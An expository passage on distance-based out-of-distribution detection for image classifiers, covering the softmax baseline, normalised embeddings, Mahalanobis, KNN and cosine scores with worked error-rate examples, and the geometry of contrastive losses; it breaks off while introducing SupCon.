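# Hyperspherical embeddings and contrastive losses for distance-based out-of-distribution detection

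## What is distance-based out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where an OOD input is usually an image of something outside the training classes, such as a bottle shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Distance-based methods use the input's embedding, the vector the network uses to represent it, and flag the input as OOD if this vector lies far from the embeddings of the training data. Many recent methods scale every embedding to length one, which places it on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. Researchers have designed training losses to arrange the classes on this sphere so that OOD inputs are easier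 to detect.

An ordinary classifier needs a detector because it chooses from a fixed list of classes and cannot answer "none of these". *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) lists some cases where this matters. A medical system may encounter a disease absent from its training data, an online shop's classifier may encounter a new kind of product, and a self-driving car may encounter an unknown object on the road. The classifier still returns one of its known classes, sometimes with high confidence.

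### The softmax baseline

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}.$$

Cross-entropy (CE) training, the standard way to fit a classifier, adjusts the network to reduce $-\log p_y$ over the training images, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1, so training favours confident answers on these images. The loss has no term for any other kind of image.

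Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector that treats a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of these probabilities, as a sign that the input is OOD. This works fairly well because networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but their confidence can still be high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%.

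They attribute much of the problem to the exponential in the softmax. If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.67. Doubling all three logits keeps their order and proportions but raises the MSP to 0.87, and doubling them again raises it to 0.98. The MSP thus depends heavily on the overall size of the logits, and an unfamiliar input can produce large logits without resembling any class.

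Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a growing constant makes the MSP tend to 1, under a mild condition on the weights. ReLU units output either their input or zero, whichever is larger, so the network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The scaled input eventually stays inside a single region, where the logits change linearly and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence.

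The theorem does not apply directly to real images because their pixel values are bounded, but a network can still be confident on images unlike its training data. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

### Embeddings and angles

Distance-based methods use the output of the encoder, which is everything in the network before the final classification layer. This output, the penultimate layer, is a list of features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), for example, used a ResNet-18 image network with 512 features. In cross-entropy (CE) training, a linear classifier takes these features directly as input. Contrastive losses, which compare embeddings with one another, usually act on the output of a projection head, a small additional network that reduces the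 features to 128 numbers.

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, the paper that introduced the training method CIDER, write the steps as follows. The encoder $f$ maps an image $\mathbf{x}$ to features $f(\mathbf{x})$, the projection head $h$ maps those to $\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = h(f(\mathbf{x}))$, and a division by length gives

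$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{z}}}{\|\tilde{\mathbf{z}}\|_2}.$$

The result is a unit vector, also called a hyperspherical embedding. It lies on the unit sphere, so only its direction matters. The detector can use a different layer from the loss. For example, Sun and colleagues measured distances between features from the penultimate layer, which they also divided by their length.

The natural measure of closeness between two unit vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is the angle between them, whose cosine is the dot product $\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{w}$. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A detector might use the cosine to the nearest class centre as its score. The two most common alternatives are the Mahalanobis score, which adjusts the distance to a class mean for the spread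 of the features, and the KNN score, which is the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding.

In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In two dimensions, they are equally likely to form any angle from 0 to 180 degrees. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that in $p$ dimensions the density of the angle $\theta$ is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{p-2}$, which for large $p$ is negligible except close to 90 degrees. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this geometrically. If one vector points to the north pole, the other almost certainly points near the equator, because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies there.

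*ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) shows that the cosine of the angle between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. With $d = 128$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$, which corresponds to roughly 5 degrees around a right angle. About 95% of random pairs therefore form an angle between 80 and 100 degrees.

Trained networks place images that share features in similar directions on the sphere, whether or not the images share a class, so an unfamiliar input can land near a class centre. Detection would be almost trivial if unfamiliar inputs landed at random instead. With ten classes, a typical OOD embedding would then lie about 80 degrees from even the nearest class centre.

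### Thresholds and error rates

For any score $S(\mathbf{x})$ that is higher for more familiar inputs, the detector accepts an input as ID if $S(\mathbf{x}) \geq \lambda$. Practitioners choose the threshold $\lambda$ using only ID data, so they don't have to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. They usually set it so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which means the detector wrongly flags about one ID input in twenty.

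To illustrate how researchers turn scores into the figures they report, suppose a detector scores 20 ID and 10 OOD test images by their cosine similarity to the nearest class centre.

| Inputs | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID (20) | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.65, 0.52 |
| OOD (10) | 0.87, 0.78, 0.68, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.25, 0.12 |

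To accept 95% of the 20 ID images, the detector must accept 19, which puts the threshold at 0.65. Three of the 10 OOD images (0.87, 0.78 and 0.68) also score above this threshold. The false positive rate at 95% acceptance of ID inputs (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at this threshold, which is 30% here. A lower FPR95 is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here an ID image) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (an OOD image). There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. The OOD image at 0.87 scores higher than nine ID images, the one at 0.78 higher than five, the one at 0.68 higher than two, and those at 0.60 and 0.55 higher than one each. The ID image scores higher in the remaining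 182 pairs, so the AUROC is 182/200 = 0.91. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The two measures can respond quite differently to the same change. If the OOD image at 0.68 had scored 0.64 instead, FPR95 would drop from 30% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.91 to 0.915. FPR95 depends on the scores near one threshold, and the least typical ID images set that threshold.

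Papers also differ in which class they count as positive, which affects comparisons of FPR95. Ming and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, and FPR95 follows that convention throughout here. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for the field, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its similarly named figure is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD images means catching all ten. This requires a threshold above 0.87, which rejects nine of the 20 ID images, so the same scores give 45% under this convention. AUROC is the same under either convention.

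The MSP does poorly on real data by these measures. Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% test accuracy, and the MSP had an FPR95 of 57.67% and an AUROC of 90.86%, averaged over five OOD datasets. A detector can therefore have an AUROC above 90% and still accept more than half of the unfamiliar inputs. Replacing the MSP with a KNN distance on the same network cut the FPR95 to 29.15%. Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 83.12% and an AUROC of 75.27% for the MSP with CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

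### Test data, near and far

Most studies train on one labelled dataset and borrow their OOD inputs from others whose classes do not overlap with it.

| Dataset | Usual role | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ID | Ten classes of animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | ID | 100 narrower classes, such as apples and bottles |
| ImageNet-100, ImageNet-200 | ID | Photographs from 100 or 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
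| SVHN | OOD | House numbers |
| Textures | OOD | Surface patterns, such as stripes |
| Places365 | OOD | Indoor and outdoor scenes |
| LSUN | OOD | Scenes, including rooms such as classrooms |
| iSUN | OOD | Natural scenes |

Both CIFAR sets contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels. Either set can be the in-distribution set, and CIFAR-100 often serves as the OOD set for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Changing an image's style or quality does not make it OOD in this sense, because a blurred photograph of a dog still belongs to the dog class.

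The difficulty of the task depends a good deal on which OOD set is paired with the training set. Near-OOD sets have content that resembles the training classes, while far-OOD sets are plainly different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small pictures of objects) as near, and SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST (handwritten digits) as far. They note that most of the OOD sets in earlier papers belong in the far group, so those papers mostly measured the easier task.

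However, ImageNet's classes are too varied for content to separate near-OOD from far-OOD sets cleanly, and Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder for ImageNet partly because of how the sets were labeled. Far-OOD is also not always easier. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, they measured an AUROC of 80.27% for the MSP on the near sets and 77.76% on the far ones.

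Flaws in the test images can also distort results. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark because their content overlapped with CIFAR classes, so a detector would have been right to accept them. They also left out a resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up without using the images' content.

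### The assumption that OOD inputs land far away

Distance-based methods assume, as Sun and colleagues state, that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the ID data in the embedding space. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) still lists this as the core assumption. On the sphere, Ming and colleagues more modestly expect OOD embeddings to fall between the ID clusters.

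Training does not guarantee either version. CE loss falls when the features separate the training classes, so a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats doesn't reduce the loss if the training data contain no dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by training a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then giving it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' features, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. This failure is called feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a classifier can discard much of the information in its input, and OOD embeddings then fall onto ID features.

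This was a harsh test because the network learned only three classes and the unfamiliar class was very close to one of them. A network trained on more classes has to learn more distinctions, so Li and colleagues also studied networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fitted an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features, although no real detector has access to the OOD features. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is probably a little too strong, since the oracle can draw only a linear boundary and a nearest-neighbour score is not limited to one. Still, a detector fitted to ID data alone seems unlikely to remove much of the remaining error.

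The assumption is still useful. The KNN results on CIFAR-10 would be impossible if OOD inputs routinely landed among the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods detect far-OOD inputs easily but are weaker on near-OOD inputs, whose features lie close to the training data. This is consistent with an assumption that usually holds but has exceptions. Without OOD examples, training can only indirectly encourage OOD inputs to land farther away, because the loss acts on the ID embeddings and an unfamiliar input's position depends on the features the network learned while arranging them.

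## How is distance measured, and why ignore vector length?

The Mahalanobis score, the KNN score and the cosine similarity to the nearest prototype (a unit vector that represents a class) make different assumptions about the shape of a class in the embedding space. They also treat an embedding's length differently, which can change the results considerably.

### The Mahalanobis score

Let $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ be the features of an image $\mathbf{x}$. The detector first averages the features of the training images in each class $c$, which gives the class mean $\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_c$. It then computes one covariance matrix for all classes together. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the difference between the features of training image $i$ and the mean of its class, the covariance over $N$ training images is

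$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{e}_i\mathbf{e}_i^\top.$$

The score of a test image is the negative of its smallest distance to a class mean, so familiar images score higher. If $\boldsymbol\delta_c$ is the difference between the test image's features and the mean of class $c$, the score is

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\min_c\,\boldsymbol\delta_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta_c.$$

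The inverse covariance shrinks distances along directions where the classes spread widely and stretches them where the classes are narrow. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance along a direction with variance 4, but 16 along a direction with variance 0.25.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) states that the formula assumes each class follows a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance. Sun and colleagues checked the first assumption with a standard normality test, and the features of each class failed it. Large samples can fail such a test because of small deviations from normality, so these failures alone don't show that the score works badly.

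The score comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The original method shifted the input slightly toward the nearest class before measuring a distance at each layer of the network, then combined these distances with learned weights. Müller and Hein note that the field has since moved to using only the penultimate layer.

### The KNN score

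The KNN score compares a test image with individual training images instead of class means. In the version of Sun and colleagues, the detector computes the penultimate features of every training image, divides each vector by its length and stores the results. It does the same for the test image, which gives a unit vector $\mathbf{z}^*$, and sorts the stored vectors by their distance from it. If $\mathbf{z}_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest, the score is

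$$S_{\text{KNN}}(\mathbf{x}) = -\|\mathbf{z}^*-\mathbf{z}_{(k)}\|_2.$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A larger $k$ prevents a few odd training images from making nearby test images look in-distribution.

For unit vectors, the squared distance is $\|\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{v}\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{u}^\top\mathbf{v}$. Sorting by distance therefore gives the same order as sorting by angle, and a distance of 1 corresponds to 60 degrees.

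The score assumes no particular shape for a class. It works as an estimate of how densely the training data fill the space around the test image. With $n$ stored vectors of $m$ features each, the estimated density is

$$\hat p(\mathbf{z}^*) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k^{\,m-1}},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the k-th neighbour and $c$ is a constant. If the detector has to look far to find $k$ neighbours, the density is low. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on $r_k$ makes the same decisions as the optimal classifier would under the estimated densities, provided that OOD features are equally likely to appear anywhere the ID density is low. Real OOD features can also land where the ID density is high, as the dogs did among the cats in the test by Li and colleagues, and no choice of $k$ would fix that.

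### The cosine to the nearest prototype

The third score is the simplest. If $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ and $\mathbf{z}$ is the normalised embedding of the test image, then

$$S_{\cos}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_c\,\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{z}.$$

This score fits the model used by Ming and colleagues, who describe the embeddings of each class by a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere with density proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{z})$. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly the embeddings gather around the prototype. If every class has the same $\kappa$, the density under a class depends only on the cosine to its prototype. Using the score therefore means assuming that each class forms one round cluster and that all clusters are equally tight. A class that is stretched in one direction or split into two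 groups violates this assumption. Ming and colleagues use this cosine to measure how well a trained network separates ID from OOD images, but their default detector uses the KNN score.

### Storage and speed

The three scores need very different amounts of memory. The table shows how many numbers must be stored for each score on two common networks, which have 512 and 2,048 penultimate features. It assumes 128-dimensional prototypes.

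| Score | What the detector stores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means and one covariance matrix | 270,000 | 6.2 million |
| KNN | Every training embedding | 25.6 million | Over 2 billion |
| Nearest prototype | One unit vector per class | 1,280 | 128,000 |

An exact calculation takes roughly one multiplication per stored number, so the table also shows roughly how much computation each test image needs. However, the KNN score can work with far fewer vectors. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training embeddings and lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 10. The FPR95 of a CE-trained network was 54.32%, compared with 54.68% for the full set.

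With the full set, KNN took 10.31 milliseconds per image, including the network itself, and the MSP took 7.04. The Mahalanobis score took 35.83 milliseconds. By the count above, Mahalanobis should be faster than a full KNN search, so the difference probably comes from the implementations.

Neither KNN nor Mahalanobis distance is always more accurate. Ming and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-100, first using features from a network trained with SupCon, a contrastive loss that pulls together embeddings of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. KNN did better on these features, with an FPR95 of 60.22% compared with 67.16% for Mahalanobis. On features from CIDER, Mahalanobis did better, with 44.39% compared with 46.89% for KNN.

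### How a long vector can mislead

The KNN and cosine scores defined above do not depend on the length of the feature vector, but the Mahalanobis score does unless the detector normalises the features first. For a two-dimensional example of why this matters, suppose class A has its mean at (5, 0), a familiar image has features P = (10, 1) and an unfamiliar image has features Q = (3, 3).

| Measure | P (familiar) | Q (unfamiliar) | Closer to class A |
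|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to the mean | 5.10 | 3.61 | Q |
| Angle to the mean | 5.7° | 45° | P |
| Euclidean distance after normalising | 0.10 | 0.77 | P |

P points in almost the same direction as the class mean but is about twice as long, and the extra length increases its plain distance from the mean, making it look unfamiliar. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) gives a similar example, using a score that measures how far a feature vector extends outside the space of the ID data. A long ID vector gets a worse score than a short OOD vector, and using the angle instead corrects the order.

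The Mahalanobis score could correct the error if it used a separate covariance for each class. Suppose class A varies mostly in length, with variance 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The distance is then 25/9 + 1/0.25 ≈ 6.8 for P and 4/9 + 9/0.25 ≈ 36.4 for Q, so P is correctly closer than Q.

But the score pools the covariance over all classes. Suppose there is also a class B of the same size, with its mean at (0, 5), that also varies mostly in length. Its variance is 0.25 along the first axis and 9 along the second, so the pooled variance is 4.625 along both. The Mahalanobis distance now ranks P and Q in the same order as the plain distance, with 5.6 for P and 2.8 for Q. A single covariance matrix cannot represent both classes because each varies mostly along a different direction. Normalising removes the variation in length before the detector estimates the covariance.

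### Evidence for normalising

In 2022, Sun and colleagues tested how normalising features affects the KNN score, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SupCon. With normalisation, the FPR95 averaged 38.47% over four OOD sets. They report that normalising improved this figure by 61.05%, so the detector without it accepted nearly every OOD image.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in vector length. ID features in this network tended to be longer than OOD features. Two long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small, while a short OOD vector can be close to the shorter ID vectors. Sun and colleagues note that Tack and colleagues had also observed longer ID features in 2020 with CSI, a contrastive method for detecting unfamiliar images.

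Müller and Hein tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models, without retraining them, to find out why the Mahalanobis score works well on some models and poorly on others that classify equally well. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, an OOD set from which its creators removed images of ImageNet classes. Another vision transformer, ViT-B/16, was less accurate, at 84.5%, but had an FPR95 of only 31.3%. Its training used "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation.

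Feature lengths vary more in SwinV2-B than in the augreg model. If a class's features followed a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, their squared lengths would stay close to $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma) + \|\hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_c\|^2$. The augreg model came close to this prediction, but the lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more, both between classes and within them. Images with short features in SwinV2-B also scored as familiar, whether they were ID or OOD.

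Müller and Hein confirmed the effect of length by rescaling this model's OOD features without changing their direction. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the length, and none when they halved it or set the features to zero. It treated the region around the origin as in-distribution, even though the class means lay elsewhere.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the test score. This lowered the FPR95 of SwinV2-B on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The following table shows averages over five OOD sets.

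| Model | FPR95, original features | FPR95, normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained with SupCon | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B/16 with augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16 with augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| Mean of all 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalising helped 41 of the 44 models, and the table includes the three exceptions. Two of them are augreg models, which already came close to meeting the Gaussian assumptions. The SupCon model improved the most. SupCon, like other contrastive losses, normalises embeddings during training, so it does not directly constrain the length of the penultimate features.

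Mahalanobis++ also fixed some failures on synthetic images, such as plain black ones. These produce weak activations and therefore short features. With SwinV2-B, the original score had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of 17 sets of such images, while the normalised score had none that high. Normalising also helped on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the mean FPR95 of eight models from 52.52% to 44.13%.

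The three scores perform differently even after vector length is removed. On NINCO with SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 31.3%, compared with 45.9% for a plain cosine score and 57.2% for KNN. The covariance still carries useful information about which directions normally vary.

### Length as a signal

If ID features are longer than OOD features, a detector that ignores length loses information that could help tell them apart. *DAVIS* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect this difference: training makes a classifier respond strongly to ID images, while OOD images tend to produce weaker and more uniform activations.

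Liu and Qin (2023) give a geometric explanation in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*. Late in classifier training, each class's features tend to shrink to a point, and the class centres tend to form a simplex arrangement, in which the angles between all pairs of centres are equal and as large as possible. This is called neural collapse. They argue that ID features must move away from the origin to form this arrangement, while nothing pushes OOD features outward.

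The argument seems incomplete, because a simplex arrangement fixes the angles and makes the lengths equal but does not require them to be large. CE training can encourage longer features, since they produce larger logits and a lower loss on correctly classified images. But CE training can't be the whole explanation either, because Sun and colleagues found longer ID features in a SupCon network.

The detector that Liu and Qin propose, called NCI, adds a length term to an angle-based score:

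$$S_{\text{NCI}}(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{w}_c,\ \mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu_G)\,\|\mathbf{w}_c\|_2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{h}\|_1.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of penultimate-layer features, $\boldsymbol\mu_G$ is the mean of all training features and $\mathbf{w}_c$ is the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class. The L1 norm $\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$ is the sum of the features' absolute values, and $\alpha$ controls the norm's influence.

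On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the length term lowered the mean FPR95 from 45.58% to 39.25%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it made almost no difference (36.26% and 36.27%). Adding the same term to the KNN score on ImageNet raised the AUROC on all five OOD sets, for example from 86.41% to 92.76% on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of living things.

If two vectors have the same Euclidean length, the one with activity spread over more features has the larger L1 norm. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, the AUROC was 66.81% without a length term, 69.12% with the Euclidean length and 73.90% with the L1 norm. Some of the L1 norm's benefit may therefore come from how activity is distributed over the features.

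Park, Jung and Teoh (2023) reintroduce vector length indirectly in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that KNN rejects far-OOD images well but is weak in the narrow gaps between classes, where a classifier's confidence is usually low. Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the classifier's confidence on an image by the image's cosine similarity to the nearest training embeddings, weighted by the classifier's confidence on those training images. The default confidence measure is the energy score, which grows with the size of the logits and so retains some information about length. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 42.73% for KNN, 40.01% for the energy score and 27.81% for NNGuide. These results don't isolate the effect of length, because the energy score also contains information about the classes.

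Vector length seems to be more useful on some datasets than on others. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that direction alone is often enough on CIFAR-10, where the best setting removes almost all of the length. On ImageNet, much weaker normalisation works better, which the paper attributes to the greater variety within each class. Intermediate choices are also possible for the Mahalanobis score, such as the radially scaled normalisation in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025), which adjusts lengths without changing directions.

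These findings are compatible with Mahalanobis++, even though it discards length and works well on ImageNet. In the models where the original Mahalanobis score fails, it makes short features look ID, whereas Liu and Qin's term makes long features look ID. Removing length from the distance and adding it back as a separate term can therefore both help, as long as ID features are longer than OOD features.

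That condition often fails in the models that Müller and Hein examined. Natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often had longer features than ID images, while noise images had short features. Liu and Qin tune NCI's $\alpha$ on images of random noise. If only noise has short features in a model, this procedure could produce a large length term that makes natural OOD images harder to detect. Normalising is the safer default for an unfamiliar model, and a length term is worth adding only after a check on natural images.

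### The layer that the detector scores

Detectors often use features from the penultimate layer even when the loss acts on the output of the projection head. *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) does this with PALM, a training method that gives each class several prototypes. PALM's losses arrange the projected embeddings around the prototypes, but the detector computes distances using the penultimate features.

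*Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with APEX, which varies the number of prototypes from class to class. APEX trains its embeddings on a sphere in 128 dimensions but applies a Mahalanobis distance to the penultimate features. It then divides the distance to each class by $1 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Conf}(c)$, where the confidence $\mathrm{Conf}(c)$ is higher for classes whose prototypes lie close to their own training embeddings and far from the prototypes of other classes. The arrangement on the sphere therefore directly affects the score only through this one scaling factor per class.

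The two layers can have quite different geometry. Suppose a projection head keeps the first of two features and drops the second. The penultimate vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same projection, so a class can be perfectly tight after the head but spread out before it. The loss affects the penultimate layer only by changing the encoder during training.

The dropped feature may be what distinguishes an OOD image, which is a reason to score the penultimate layer instead of the projected one. Sun and colleagues compared the two on their SupCon-trained ImageNet network, where the penultimate layer has 2,048 features and the projected layer has 128. The penultimate layer gave a lower FPR95 on every OOD set, and they suggest that it preserves more information. The comparison covers only one network and one loss, so a loss designed to separate ID from OOD embeddings might narrow the gap.

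CIDER's loss also acts on the projected embeddings. In the main text, Ming and colleagues describe the KNN score as a cosine similarity between unit-length features without naming the layer. They take the score from Sun and colleagues, who use the penultimate layer, and they measure classification accuracy on normalised penultimate features. But their formulas for the angles between and within classes use the projected embeddings and their prototypes. If the detector uses penultimate features, wider angles between the prototypes can improve detection only to the extent that those features have also changed.

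## What geometry do standard contrastive losses produce?

A contrastive loss falls when the embeddings of related images ("positives") in a training batch move closer together and those of other images ("negatives") move farther apart. Researchers designed the two standard versions, one that uses labels and one that doesn't, for image recognition. The first contrastive OOD detectors mostly used them unchanged.

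### The self-supervised loss

SimCLR, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2020, learns from images without labels. For each of the $N$ images in a batch, it creates two random variations, or views, for example by cropping the image and changing its colours. Each view takes a turn as the anchor. If $j(i)$ is the other view of the same image, the loss for anchor $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\mathbf{z}_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\mathbf{z}_a/\tau)}.$$

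This form is usually called InfoNCE. The numerator grows with the cosine between the two views of the same image, which lowers the loss. The denominator sums over all $2N-1$ other views in the batch, so the loss also falls when the anchor moves away from the $2N-2$ views of other images.

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes the loss concentrate more on the nearest negatives. Suppose the anchor has a cosine of 0.9 with its positive and cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 with two negatives. The loss pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share of the denominator. With $\tau = 0.5$, the shares are 31% and 12%. With $\tau = 0.1$, they are 4.7% and 0.03%, so the push from the nearer negative is about 150 times as strong as from the other.

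### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the effect of this loss with two measures. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit-length embedding of $\mathbf{x}$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs}}\,\|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{y})\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{random pairs}}\,e^{-t\|f(\mathbf{x})-f(\mathbf{y})\|^2},$$

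where $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. Alignment is good when the two views of an image lie close together, and uniformity is good when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere. Lower values are better for both.

Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$\underbrace{-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{x})^\top f(\mathbf{y})\big]}_{\text{alignment}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}^-}\big[e^{f(\mathbf{x}^-)^\top f(\mathbf{x})/\tau}\big]}_{\text{uniformity}}.$$

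The alignment part of the loss is lowest when both views of every image have the same embedding. The uniformity part is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if an encoder can achieve this. No encoder can do both perfectly on a finite training set, because perfect alignment leaves only one point per image, and a finite number of points can't cover the whole sphere evenly.

Uniformity measures how evenly individual image embeddings are spread, regardless of their labels, so it differs from the distance between classes. If three classes each fill a third of a circle, the embeddings are perfectly uniform and the class centres are 120 degrees apart. An OOD embedding would then always land among training data. If each class shrinks to a single point, the centres can still be 120 degrees apart, but most of the circle is empty, so an OOD embedding would almost never land among training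 data.

Self-supervised training groups images by class to some extent, even though it treats images of two different dogs as negatives. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) explains this by comparing a close variant of the self-supervised loss with a version that removes same-class images from the negatives. With $C$ classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most $\log(1 + e^2/(C-1))$, which is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100. Same-class negatives therefore matter less as the number of classes grows.

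However, their loss has no temperature. With $\tau = 0.1$, the $e^2$ in the bound would become $e^{20}$, making the bound too loose to be useful. Luthra and colleagues also note that two losses can have similar values without producing similar embeddings. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, assigning each test image to the nearest class centre was correct 85.3% of the time after label-free training and 95.7% after label-aware training. The classes were recognisable in both cases but less distinct without labels.

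### What SupCon changes

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, introduced SupCon, which counts every view from the anchor's class as a positive. Let $P(i)$ be the set of these views, excluding the anchor itself, and let $P_{ia}$ be the share of view $a$ in the denominator of the self-supervised loss. SupCon averages the negative logarithm of this share over the positives:

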